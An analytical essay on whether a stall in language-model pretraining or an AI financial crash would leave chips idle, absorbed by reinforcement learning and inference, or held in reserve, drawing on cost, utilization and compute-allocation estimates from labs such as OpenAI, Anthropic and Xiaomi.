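*If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* connects a crash with a stall more directly, since on its account a stall would be one of the causes of the crash. The writer strongly suspects a bubble, because investors are counting on AI to raise productivity greatly and the evidence doesn't yet show that it has. The writer also thinks that language models have fundamental weaknesses and that progress from scaling is slowing, partly because each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller practical benefit than the one before.

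Others are less definite. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicts that the bubble will eventually pop, perhaps in six months or three years, and might even cause a US recession. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* claims only that there might be a bubble. It lists possible signs of one, including very low returns on business investment in generative AI, no surge in new software, and AI companies that make no profit while spending more and more on compute.

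Weak demand became a less convincing sign in 2026. Epoch reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Companies can still go bankrupt while their revenue is growing if they have borrowed against even faster growth. But many paying customers would remain after such a crash, so whoever took over the data centers would have a reason to keep them running.

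Even after a severe crash, the decay view would hold only if the successor also arrived late. Newman says that, until recently, GPUs were conventionally thought to have a useful life of three to five years. Forecasts of when a successor will arrive are much vaguer. One critic of Byrnes argued that if language models fizzled out, there would be no compelling reason to expect a much better kind of AI in the next five or ten years. Neuroscientists have long tried to understand the brain and still haven't found its main algorithm.

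Another participant in that discussion replied that experiments on the scale of a human brain had only recently become cheap. By his rough estimate, the brain performs the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. That much computing cost about $200,000 when he wrote in 2025, and he expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. Based on reasons like this alone, he would put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than about 25%. If the yearly chance is constant, that works out to 13% for the first five years, so today's chips would probably be obsolete before AGI arrived. But his estimate was for AGI, and researchers could find a successor to pretraining much sooner, because a successor only has to make better use of extra compute than pretraining does during a stall.

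A crash might even help them find it. One forum commenter worried that if AI companies stopped training, the price of compute would slump for as long as the existing GPUs lasted, three years or more by his estimate. By then many researchers would have concluded that making language models larger was a dead end. Without pressure to release products based on those models, they could follow their own curiosity on very cheap hardware. Another commenter expected that a company such as Google would survive a crash in reasonable shape and could hire researchers from failed competitors and take over their almost-finished data centers. For a few years after a crash, then, the chips might be a reserve held by new owners.

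### Where the views conflict

The absorption and reserve views are compatible if owners can redirect chips that are already in use. Absorption means that few chips are idle, while a reserve requires only that someone could redirect many chips when a good enough method came along. Both views could be right about the earlier company with 100,000 chips, which had few idle but could redirect most of them within a month.

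Using the chips for inference could even preserve the reserve. Inference revenue would pay for electricity, repairs and replacements during a stall, so the stock would stay modern and might continue to grow. The possible jump in scale would be just as large with all the chips in use, as long as researchers had tried the new method on only a small number of them.

The two views do conflict over whether the new method would stay small-scale for long. If laboratories scaled up every promising experiment as soon as it showed results, they would make most of the potential jump in small steps. The reserve view therefore holds only if people overlook the method or can't get it to work until late.

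The disagreement among the three views comes down to these questions:

1. Would a pretraining stall reduce revenue? Customers might continue to buy more of what current models can do, or they might be spending now mainly because they expect the next models to be better.
2. How easily can chips move between kinds of work? For absorption, pretraining clusters have to be good at RL and inference. For a reserve, it must also be possible to bring chips back together for a large training run.
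3. How much of their compute do laboratories devote to final pretraining runs? If the share is small, a stall will release few chips.
4. Are any chips idle now, and if so, are they spare or just waiting for power and installation?
5. How long will the chips be worth running, compared with the wait for a successor?
6. Who has to keep paying if demand falls? Long contracts could keep data centers open through a slump, while debts could force their owners to sell.
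7. Would a successor method run well on hardware that companies chose for language models?
8. Who controls enough chips to start a very large run, and what would convince them to do it?
9. How far can developers scale up a new method in one step? They may have to test it at several sizes first, and the existing stock would then save them the wait for new chips without saving them the time for the tests.

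## Whether pretraining clusters can run reinforcement learning and inference

If a company stopped enlarging its pretraining runs, it could use the same chips for reinforcement learning (RL) or inference almost immediately, because all three involve the same kinds of model and calculation. But they need arithmetic, memory and communication in different proportions, so a cluster that suits one may suit another less well. Companies would also have little reason to move the chips to RL unless it kept improving models when given much more compute.

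### Arithmetic and memory

A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. In pretraining, the chip has the whole text from the start, so it can process thousands of tokens each time it reads a parameter, and it spends most of its time on arithmetic. The chips in a run also have to combine their results at every update so that they all continue with the same model. One slow chip or connection can hold up thousands of others, so developers give pretraining clusters very fast networks.

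Generating text is different because each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read the parameters again for every token. It also reads the KV cache, which stores earlier results so that the chip doesn't have to recalculate the whole conversation each time. Memory speed therefore usually limits how fast the chip generates text, and memory capacity limits how many conversations it can handle at once.

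Engineers estimate these limits with a roofline model, which compares the time needed for arithmetic with the time needed to read the data. The longer of the two sets the minimum time for the job. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and by Nvidia's specifications it has 80 GB of memory that it can read at about 3.35 TB per second. Suppose it runs a model with 30 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 60 GB in total. For one token,

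reading the parameters takes 60 GB / 3.35 TB per second ≈ 17.9 milliseconds

arithmetic takes 2 × 30 × 10⁹ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 0.06 milliseconds.

The chip therefore uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. It can use more by generating a token for each of many conversations every time it reads the parameters. If it had nothing else to read, about 295 conversations would use its full capacity. But each conversation needs its own cache. If the cache for an 8,000-token conversation takes up 2 GB, only ten such conversations fit in the 20 GB left over.

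| Work on one H100 | Data to read | Reading time | Arithmetic time | Arithmetic capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token for 1 conversation | 62 GB | 18.5 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.3% |
| One token for each of 10 conversations | 80 GB | 23.9 ms | 0.6 ms | 2.5% |
| One pass over a text of 8,000 tokens | 60 GB | 17.9 ms | 485 ms | up to 100% |

Extra memory would help only up to a point, because each additional conversation adds about 0.6 milliseconds of reading and only 0.06 milliseconds of arithmetic. The chip could never use more than about 10% of its arithmetic capacity on conversations this long. Developers can raise that limit by changing the model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, in which 60 of the 70 layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, so only the other ten need a cache of the whole conversation.

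Estimates of utilization in practice show a similar gap between pretraining and RL. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates training costs by assuming an MFU of 15–35% for pretraining. This is lower than the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs, because the calculation is for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. For RL, the main text gives a range of 5–20% and the appendix gives 1–10%, without explaining the difference. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, the same number of operations occupies a chip for about twice as long in RL as in pretraining using the main text's RL range, and about seven times as long using the appendix's.

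RL can therefore occupy a whole cluster while performing far fewer operations than pretraining would. Another job can't simply use the idle arithmetic capacity, because the chips' memory may already be running at full speed.

### The reinforcement-learning cycle

The RL system that Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2.6 repeats five steps:

1. Rollout workers, which are chips running copies of the model, generate 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks. Each attempt is called a rollout, and there are about 25,000 in all.
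2. Environments respond to what the model does. For a programming task, the environment might run the model's code and return the error messages.
3. Graders score the attempts, either with automatic tests or by having another model judge them.
4. The learner, a separate part of the system, compares each attempt with the average for the same task. It then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.
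5. The learner sends the new parameters to the rollout workers, and the cycle starts again.

If 4 of the 16 attempts at a task succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from them, so a task is useful only while the model solves it sometimes but not always.

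Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the Pro model. Rollouts, in which the model generates attempts, accounted for 43.8% of the cost, the learner for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. More than half the cost therefore went to generating and grading attempts, but the learner still needed a lot of ordinary training capacity.

This run allows a rough check of the two utilization ranges. It processed about 100 billion tokens over some 30 updates, and the model uses 42 billion of its parameters for each token. Generation takes two operations per parameter for each token and learning takes six, so together they required about 3 × 10²² FLOP. If Xiaomi paid $2.50 per hour for chips like the H100, its budget bought about a million chip-hours, enough for 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed. The MFU would then be about 1%. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out grading, discarded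 attempts and the extra computation for long texts, but it still fits the lower range better.

In a simple RL system, each step has to finish before the next one starts, which wastes a lot of chip time. In the three production workloads that *Seer* (2025) examined, rollouts took 63–87% of each cycle. In one workload, a few extremely long attempts accounted for nearly half of the rollout time, while other chips had little left to do. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that chips can be idle for up to 60% of a cycle, waiting for data from another step. A pretraining cluster moved to RL could therefore be poorly used unless the company also had good RL software.

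### Asynchronous training and stale data

Most recent systems reduce the waiting by running the steps asynchronously, so rollout workers keep generating attempts while the learner updates the model. For its open model *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI also replaced a worker's parameters in the middle of an attempt, without stopping the worker. The institute reports that this made RL up to four times faster on the same hardware without reducing accuracy.

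The drawback is that some attempts come from older versions of the model. The learner can partly correct for this stale data by weighting each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability when a worker generated it. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, the token counts twice as much. The correction becomes unreliable when the two versions differ too much, so Xiaomi initially ignored tokens whose weight was below 0.2 or above 5. It trained with a staleness of four updates.

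An attempt can become stale while a worker is still generating it or while the finished attempt waits for the learner. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) uses this distinction to decide which attempts to discard. Long attempts arrive later than short ones. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a learner that takes attempts in order of arrival will therefore receive too many short ones at the start, and might learn a false connection between length and success.

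*ReFlow* expresses the overall trade-off as a product:

performance = samples processed per unit of time × improvement per sample.

If asynchronous training doubles the number of samples but each one improves the model 30% less, the model still improves 1.4 times as fast as before. Allowing even older samples eventually brings little benefit, because the chips are already busy most of the time and the samples keep getting worse.

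*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that developers can keep this problem under control. The paper compares a method that continuously passes new parameters to the workers with an older asynchronous method that works in batches. The two reached similar final performance, but continuous updating used less compute because the chips spent less time idle. Continuous updating worked best when the learner could get up to eight updates ahead of the workers.

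### Reinforcement learning across several sites

Unlike chips in a pretraining run, rollout workers don't need to exchange results with one another after every update. They send back attempts, which contain little data, and receive new parameters, which contain a lot. If a company can shrink the parameter transfer enough, it can put the workers in different cities or even on different continents.

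*AuroraRL* (2026) tested this with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions across North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the system cut the data sent in each update by a factor of 79. The full model takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so sending it takes about 13 seconds at 10 gigabits per second and about two minutes at 1 gigabit per second. The smaller update takes about 0.2 and 1.6 seconds at those speeds. Overall, the system processed 2.4 to 9.5 times as much as one that sent the full model each time, and came within 8.91% of an ideal system in a single data center.

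Companies have also done this with much larger models. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2 by further pretraining an existing model and then applying large-scale RL, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, and Cursor used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four, according to *Cursor Composer 2 report deep dive*. Fireworks AI, which provided Cursor's inference, says in *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* that it made the transfers about 98% smaller and that the workers were only minutes behind the learner. At one byte per parameter and 10 gigabits per second, this would cut the transfer time from about 14 minutes to 17 seconds. However, Fireworks was promoting its own service and does not compare this setup with a single site.

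Fireworks also says that Cursor generated rollouts on chips that were serving customers. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that at least one AI laboratory already used its inference chips to generate training data when customers needed them less. *RLBoost* (2025) describes a system that can add preemptible machines to an RL run that is already under way. Cloud companies rent these machines out cheaply but can take them back at short notice. According to *TensorHub* (2026), adding them raised training throughput by up to 1.97 times.

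RL can therefore use chips that would be hard to combine for a large pretraining run. A company that moved a pretraining cluster to RL would still have its fast network and could return the cluster to pretraining later. But if a company added small, scattered sites for rollouts during the stall, those sites would be much less useful to a successor method that needed all its chips to run in sync.

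### What a pretraining cluster might lack

Older clusters have less memory in each group of closely linked chips. A standard H100 server links eight chips with a total of 640 GB, while Nvidia's newer GB200 racks link 72 chips with about 13 TB. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of MiMo-V2.6-Pro would fill about 510 GB. That would leave about 16 GB per chip for caches on the H100 server and more than 170 GB per chip on the GB200 rack, mostly because each GB200 chip has over twice as much memory.

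The size of the group matters more for larger models. A model ten times the size of MiMo-V2.6-Pro would still fit in one rack, but with caches included it would need at least nine of the older servers, and its parts would have to communicate over the slower connections between those servers for every token. Patel and Kourabi expect the racks to help RL in particular, because the racks can handle more attempts at each task, longer tasks and larger models as judges. The H100 clusters of 2023 and 2024 would be better suited to RL on mid-sized models.

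Software can make up for some of the missing memory. While a model waits for a tool to respond, Xiaomi's system moves the model's cache from the AI chip to the server's ordinary memory, making room on the chip for other attempts. But late in the RL run for Xiaomi's smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the attempts grew so long that they overfilled the ordinary memory too, which interrupted the run.

RL also needs many ordinary processors, since most environments run on servers without AI chips. Cursor says Composer 2 used hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments. A company that planned its cluster for pretraining might not have enough ordinary processors, but it could rent them elsewhere, much as Cursor used processors in separate regions. Simulated physical worlds are harder to accommodate because they may need graphics hardware, which AI chips such as the H100 mostly lack.

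For inference, the company has to consider how long customers will wait. In the roofline example, a single conversation receives about 54 tokens per second. With ten conversations, the chip produces about 420 tokens per second in total, but each conversation receives only 42. Patel and Kourabi say that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company short of chips, served customers at just 20 tokens per second so that it could serve more at once. RL has no customers waiting, so it can use larger batches, although each attempt then takes longer and is more stale when it finishes.

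A remote location is a smaller problem. Sending a message across a continent and back usually takes less than a tenth of a second, while generating a 500-token answer at 50 tokens per second takes ten seconds. Most customers wouldn't notice that their answers came from a distant training site.

### How much compute reinforcement learning can use

Companies could move most pretraining chips to RL, but whether they would want to depends on how much RL improved their models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers shifted their attention from pretraining to RL after GPT-4. But Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that RL couldn't replace pretraining for long because it needs enormous increases in compute for the same gains.

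Ord started with two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. They show the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, as OpenAI gave it more compute for RL or more compute for inference. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the RL line was half as steep, so

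increase in RL compute ≈ (increase in inference compute)².

Using ten times as much compute for RL improves a model roughly as much as letting it generate three times as many tokens. Ord combined this with estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute helps about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. On these figures, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

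When reinforcement learning (RL) made up only a small part of training compute, increasing it added little to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company's RL compute had already matched its pretraining compute.

The argument has some weaknesses. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, so Ord had to estimate the scale from the spacing. He inferred how much RL went into GPT-5 from its results, so GPT-5 isn't an independent test of the pattern. The millionfold figure is the product of two rough estimates and could be wrong by a large factor.

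Even if Ord's ratio is right, a tenfold increase in RL can be worth paying for. Suppose a company has spent *T* on training a model, half of it on RL, and will spend *D* on serving it. Increasing RL tenfold costs an extra 4.5*T*. Having the model generate three times as many tokens costs an extra 2*D* and gives roughly the same improvement. RL is therefore cheaper if *D* is more than 2.25*T*.

Ord expects companies to turn to inference as RL becomes too expensive, so the chips might still be used. His argument therefore weakens the claim that AI would keep improving quickly during a pretraining stall more than it weakens the claim that other work would occupy the chips.

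Khatri and colleagues studied the returns to RL more systematically, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that the success rate *R* after an amount of compute *C* follows an S-shaped curve:

*R* − *R*₀ = (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* determines how steep the curve is. In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000.

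The curve implies that a fixed model trained on a fixed set of problems can benefit from only a limited amount of compute. In one comparison, *B* was about 2. At that value, the model achieves 80% of its possible gain with twice *C*mid, 94% with four times and 99% with ten times. Further compute is almost useless unless the developer can raise the ceiling.

More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling on RL performance from 0.52 to 0.61 in one experiment, and letting the model write longer answers also helped. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook a smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute, but this comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model. If companies stopped pretraining larger models during a stall, they would lose one of the main ways to make more RL worthwhile.

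These results fit Ord's view that the straight lines on OpenAI's charts were probably the middle of an S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues make a stronger case that developers can predict what more RL will achieve, and that a better method can achieve more than extra compute. Their evidence comes mainly from mathematics problems similar to those the models trained on.

Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis draw a more optimistic conclusion from OpenAI's record. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, they write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and conclude that 18 months of progress came entirely from RL and other post-training. If they are right about the shared base, OpenAI kept up with its competitors during that time without a better pretrained model. This is compatible with Ord's account, since he accepts that the early gains were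 large but argues that repeating them would take far more compute.

Other companies may still be able to scale up RL while adding relatively little to their total compute. Kourabi and Patel put post-training at around 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably less than 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company at 5% can increase its RL compute twentyfold before it equals pretraining compute.

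They see a shortage of suitable tasks as a major obstacle. Pretraining could use text from the whole internet, but developers have to construct most RL tasks. One automated project started with 450,000 proposed code changes and got 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5%. OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites for training, often at about $20,000 each. The total, several million dollars, is small compared with the cost of compute, so the difficulty is probably making enough good tasks rather than paying for them. Developers also have to replace tasks as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they permanently removed any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

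*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that RL tasks have to be varied as well as numerous. Two models trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to one model's training improved its programming but did not help on every other task. When the models had 1,024 attempts at each problem, RL often reduced the number they could solve at least once, especially in mathematics. It had made them more reliable at some approaches but less likely to use others. The models were small, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, and training lasted only 200 updates.

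Xiaomi's results are more encouraging because its models trained on a broad mixture of tasks. The Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during RL, and the Flash model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. Performance on office software and visual design also improved. However, the models generally used more tokens as they improved, which is consistent with Ord's view that much of the benefit of RL comes from longer reasoning. Xiaomi's previous Pro model had scored only 19.0 on DeepSWE, so about three-quarters of the improvement between the two generations came before this RL run began.

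These experiments all used far less compute than a pretraining stall could free. A three-month pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 430,000 H100s, which would provide about 930 million chip-hours in that time. That is roughly 900 times the estimate for Xiaomi's run and thousands of times the longest run by Khatri and colleagues. Grok 4 is the best-known attempt at RL on the scale of pretraining. However, its disappointing results may reflect xAI's methods, and the company hasn't published measurements showing how much the last tenfold increase in RL contributed.

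## How laboratories divide compute between experiments, final runs and serving

For a company the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025, a three-month pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 6% of a year's computing. The rest goes to inference and experiment compute. Experiment compute is all research computing other than final training runs, such as small trials, synthetic data and unreleased models. A pretraining stall would therefore free few chips directly, but a laboratory might choose to reassign many more.

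### OpenAI's budget in 2024

Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 budget from documents that the company gave investors and journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which would mean that OpenAI spent $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch added the two and got about $5 billion for research and development.

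Only about $500 million of this went to the final runs of released models. To estimate that part, Epoch took the models that OpenAI released or announced between about March 2024 and March 2025, since a model usually comes out some months after its training. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the geometric midpoints of those ranges, the cost is

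63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

For the other models, including GPT-4o and the first reasoning models, Epoch estimated the FLOP and converted them into dollars. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the total. Even at the upper ends of all three of its ranges, the GPT-4.5 run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the research budget.

The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last months of the year are projections. The figures also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. But they are consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion, since an inference cost of $1.8 billion would leave a plausible margin of about 50%.

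Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

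MiniMax's share is particularly uncertain because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. That is probably too low, because the total still includes MiniMax's spending on video research.

Companies behind the frontier might use a larger share of their compute for final runs, since they can copy what worked for others and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this hypothesis but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

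These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably different. Researchers lose chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between experiments, while a final run keeps its chips busy. If final runs had twice the utilization of experiments and took 10% of the spending, they would account for about 18% of the FLOP. Spending is the more useful measure for estimating the effects of a stall, because cancelling a run frees all of its chip-hours, including any it would have used inefficiently.

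### Research and serving since 2025

OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on research in 2024. In 2025 the split between research and inference was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research spending grew that year, but inference spending grew faster.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Infobae estimated that GPT-6 Astra's training run cost $500 million to $1 billion. If half of OpenAI's compute spending goes to research, that run would be only 2–4% of the research budget. The share for all final runs must be higher, because OpenAI has released other models in 2026. The cost of the run and the share that goes to research are both guesses, but there is no sign in these figures that final runs have come to dominate the research budget.

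The best recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on October 26, 2026. A US company has to publish this form before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) combines amounts from the filing with its own estimates.

| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin of the figure |
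|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | The filing |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | The filing |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware |

By these estimates, the share for training, research and internal use rose from about half to two-thirds, while OpenAI's research share had fallen the year before. But the last row includes inference from Anthropic's own staff using Claude. The company manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose the split between training, research and serving, so outsiders can't calculate what share its final runs take.

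Using articles in The Information, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or $6.8 billion in total. A draft of the prospectus gave $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Epoch AI's total was therefore about 7% too low, but the draft's total doesn't show whether its split between research and inference was right.

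Anthropic writes that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026). Its compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. About $5 billion of its costs came from short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If Anthropic had cancelled a large training run that summer, it could have used the freed chips to serve more customers or rented fewer chips at short-term prices.

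### How a stall would change the division

More training compute can partly replace inference compute, and vice versa. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses this tradeoff to work out how a company should divide its compute. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it. If ten times as much training compute would let it get equally good answers with a tenth of the inference compute, it can use 10 units for each and cut the total from 101 to 20.

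More generally, suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^*β* lets the company divide inference compute by 10^*α* without making the answers worse. The total is lowest when

training share = *α* / (*α* + *β*).

By Toby Ord's rough figures, *β* is 2 and *α* is 3 for pretraining, so training should get 60% of compute. For RL, *β* is also 2 but *α* is only 1, so if a stall left RL as the only kind of training still worth enlarging, training's share should fall to a third. The freed compute would then go mostly to inference, provided that customers would pay for it.

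The formula covers training and running a finished model, so it doesn't indicate how much compute a company should use for experiments. It also assumes that the company can predict demand. The company can trade training compute against inference compute only within a limited range.

### What cancelling a larger run would free

Suppose a laboratory has a million chips and uses half of them for serving, as OpenAI did in 2025. If final runs take a tenth of its research compute, its chips are divided like this over a year:

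| Use | Average number of chips | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | 500,000 | 50% |
| Experiments | 450,000 | 45% |
| Final runs | 50,000 | 5% |

The 50,000 is an average over the year, and could come from a single three-month run on 200,000 chips. Cancelling that run would free a fifth of the laboratory's chips for those three months, but only 5% of its computing over the year.

A stall might free even less, because even if larger runs became unprofitable, the laboratory could still benefit from training a new model of the same size on newer data. Suppose it expected to have three million chips the next year and had planned to make its final run three times as large. Repeating the old run instead would free an average of 100,000 chips, or about 3% of the total.

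This leaves out the experiments that prepare for a larger run, such as trial runs to check that a design still works at greater scale. In a stall they would lose much of their purpose. If they made up half the experiments in the first example, cancelling them along with the final run would free 275,000 chips, more than a quarter of the total. No laboratory has published what share of its experiments are of this kind. A laboratory's researchers would probably have other experiments waiting for the chips anyway.

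The experiment budget is the easiest large pool of compute to redirect. A laboratory can stop most experiments without breaking a promise to a customer, and the main drawback is that some research finishes later. Taking chips from customers is much more expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. Some customers bring in less than the average, but a new method would have to look very promising before a company gave up much of that income.

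If the laboratory in the example had tested a successor method on 5,000 chips, it could try the method at 30 times that scale by stopping a third of its other experiments, or at 90 times by stopping all of them, without turning away any customers. This assumes that the research chips suit the method and can work together on one run, which may not be true if they are of several types or at different sites.

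### How much compute new methods have needed

A laboratory could also keep the freed chips in research and run more experiments at once, hoping to find a successor sooner. Whether this would work depends on how much compute such discoveries take. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.

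These innovations often took very little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used by nearly all language models today, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 30% utilization, one H100 could do that in a day and a half. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP because they are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run over many chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s combined.

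Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible with the FLOP used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s. This supports the reserve view's premise that researchers can find a better method on a small fraction of the installed chips. It also suggests that many discoveries did not have to wait for more chips, because many groups already had enough.

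But among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold per year and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold per year, so researchers were also spending more. They may have needed the extra computing, or they may have used larger clusters simply because they were available. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. At 30% utilization, that would take 39 days. The laboratory in the example could run 450 projects of that size at once on its experiment chips.

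The study probably understates how much compute a laboratory uses to find a useful innovation. It counts only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed ideas and most of the later work to confirm that an innovation still helps in a large model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also keep many of their methods secret. But researchers with less compute might have reached the same results with fewer or smaller experiments.

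### Whether more experiments would shorten a stall

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiment compute determines how fast algorithms improve. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

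In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the algorithms *A*. Algorithms improve at the rate

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*,

where *E* is experiment compute. A higher *λ* means that extra experiments help more, and a higher *β* means that new improvements become harder to find more quickly. (This *β* is unrelated to the one in the formula for dividing compute.) Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

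growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*),

where *γ* is the sensitivity of the time horizon to training compute. If *C* and *E* both grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. With OpenAI's own forecasts of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that agents will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if the old growth in compute had continued.

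As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in a family use nearly the same algorithms. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute on a logarithmic scale, at a similar rate in both families. It levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. The comparison tests only the effect of training compute, so it provides no evidence that experiments drive algorithmic improvement.

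The paper is about slower growth in compute of every kind, but its formula can also describe a stall in which only training runs stop growing. The paper estimates *λ*/*β* at 0.95, based on OpenAI. If *C* stays constant and *E* grows as before, the time horizon grows at about half its former rate (0.95 / 1.95). This holds only if better algorithms can still produce gains that larger runs no longer can. If a stall meant that models had stopped benefiting from better pretraining of any kind, more pretraining experiments would not help, and researchers would need a source of progress that the paper's model doesn't describe.

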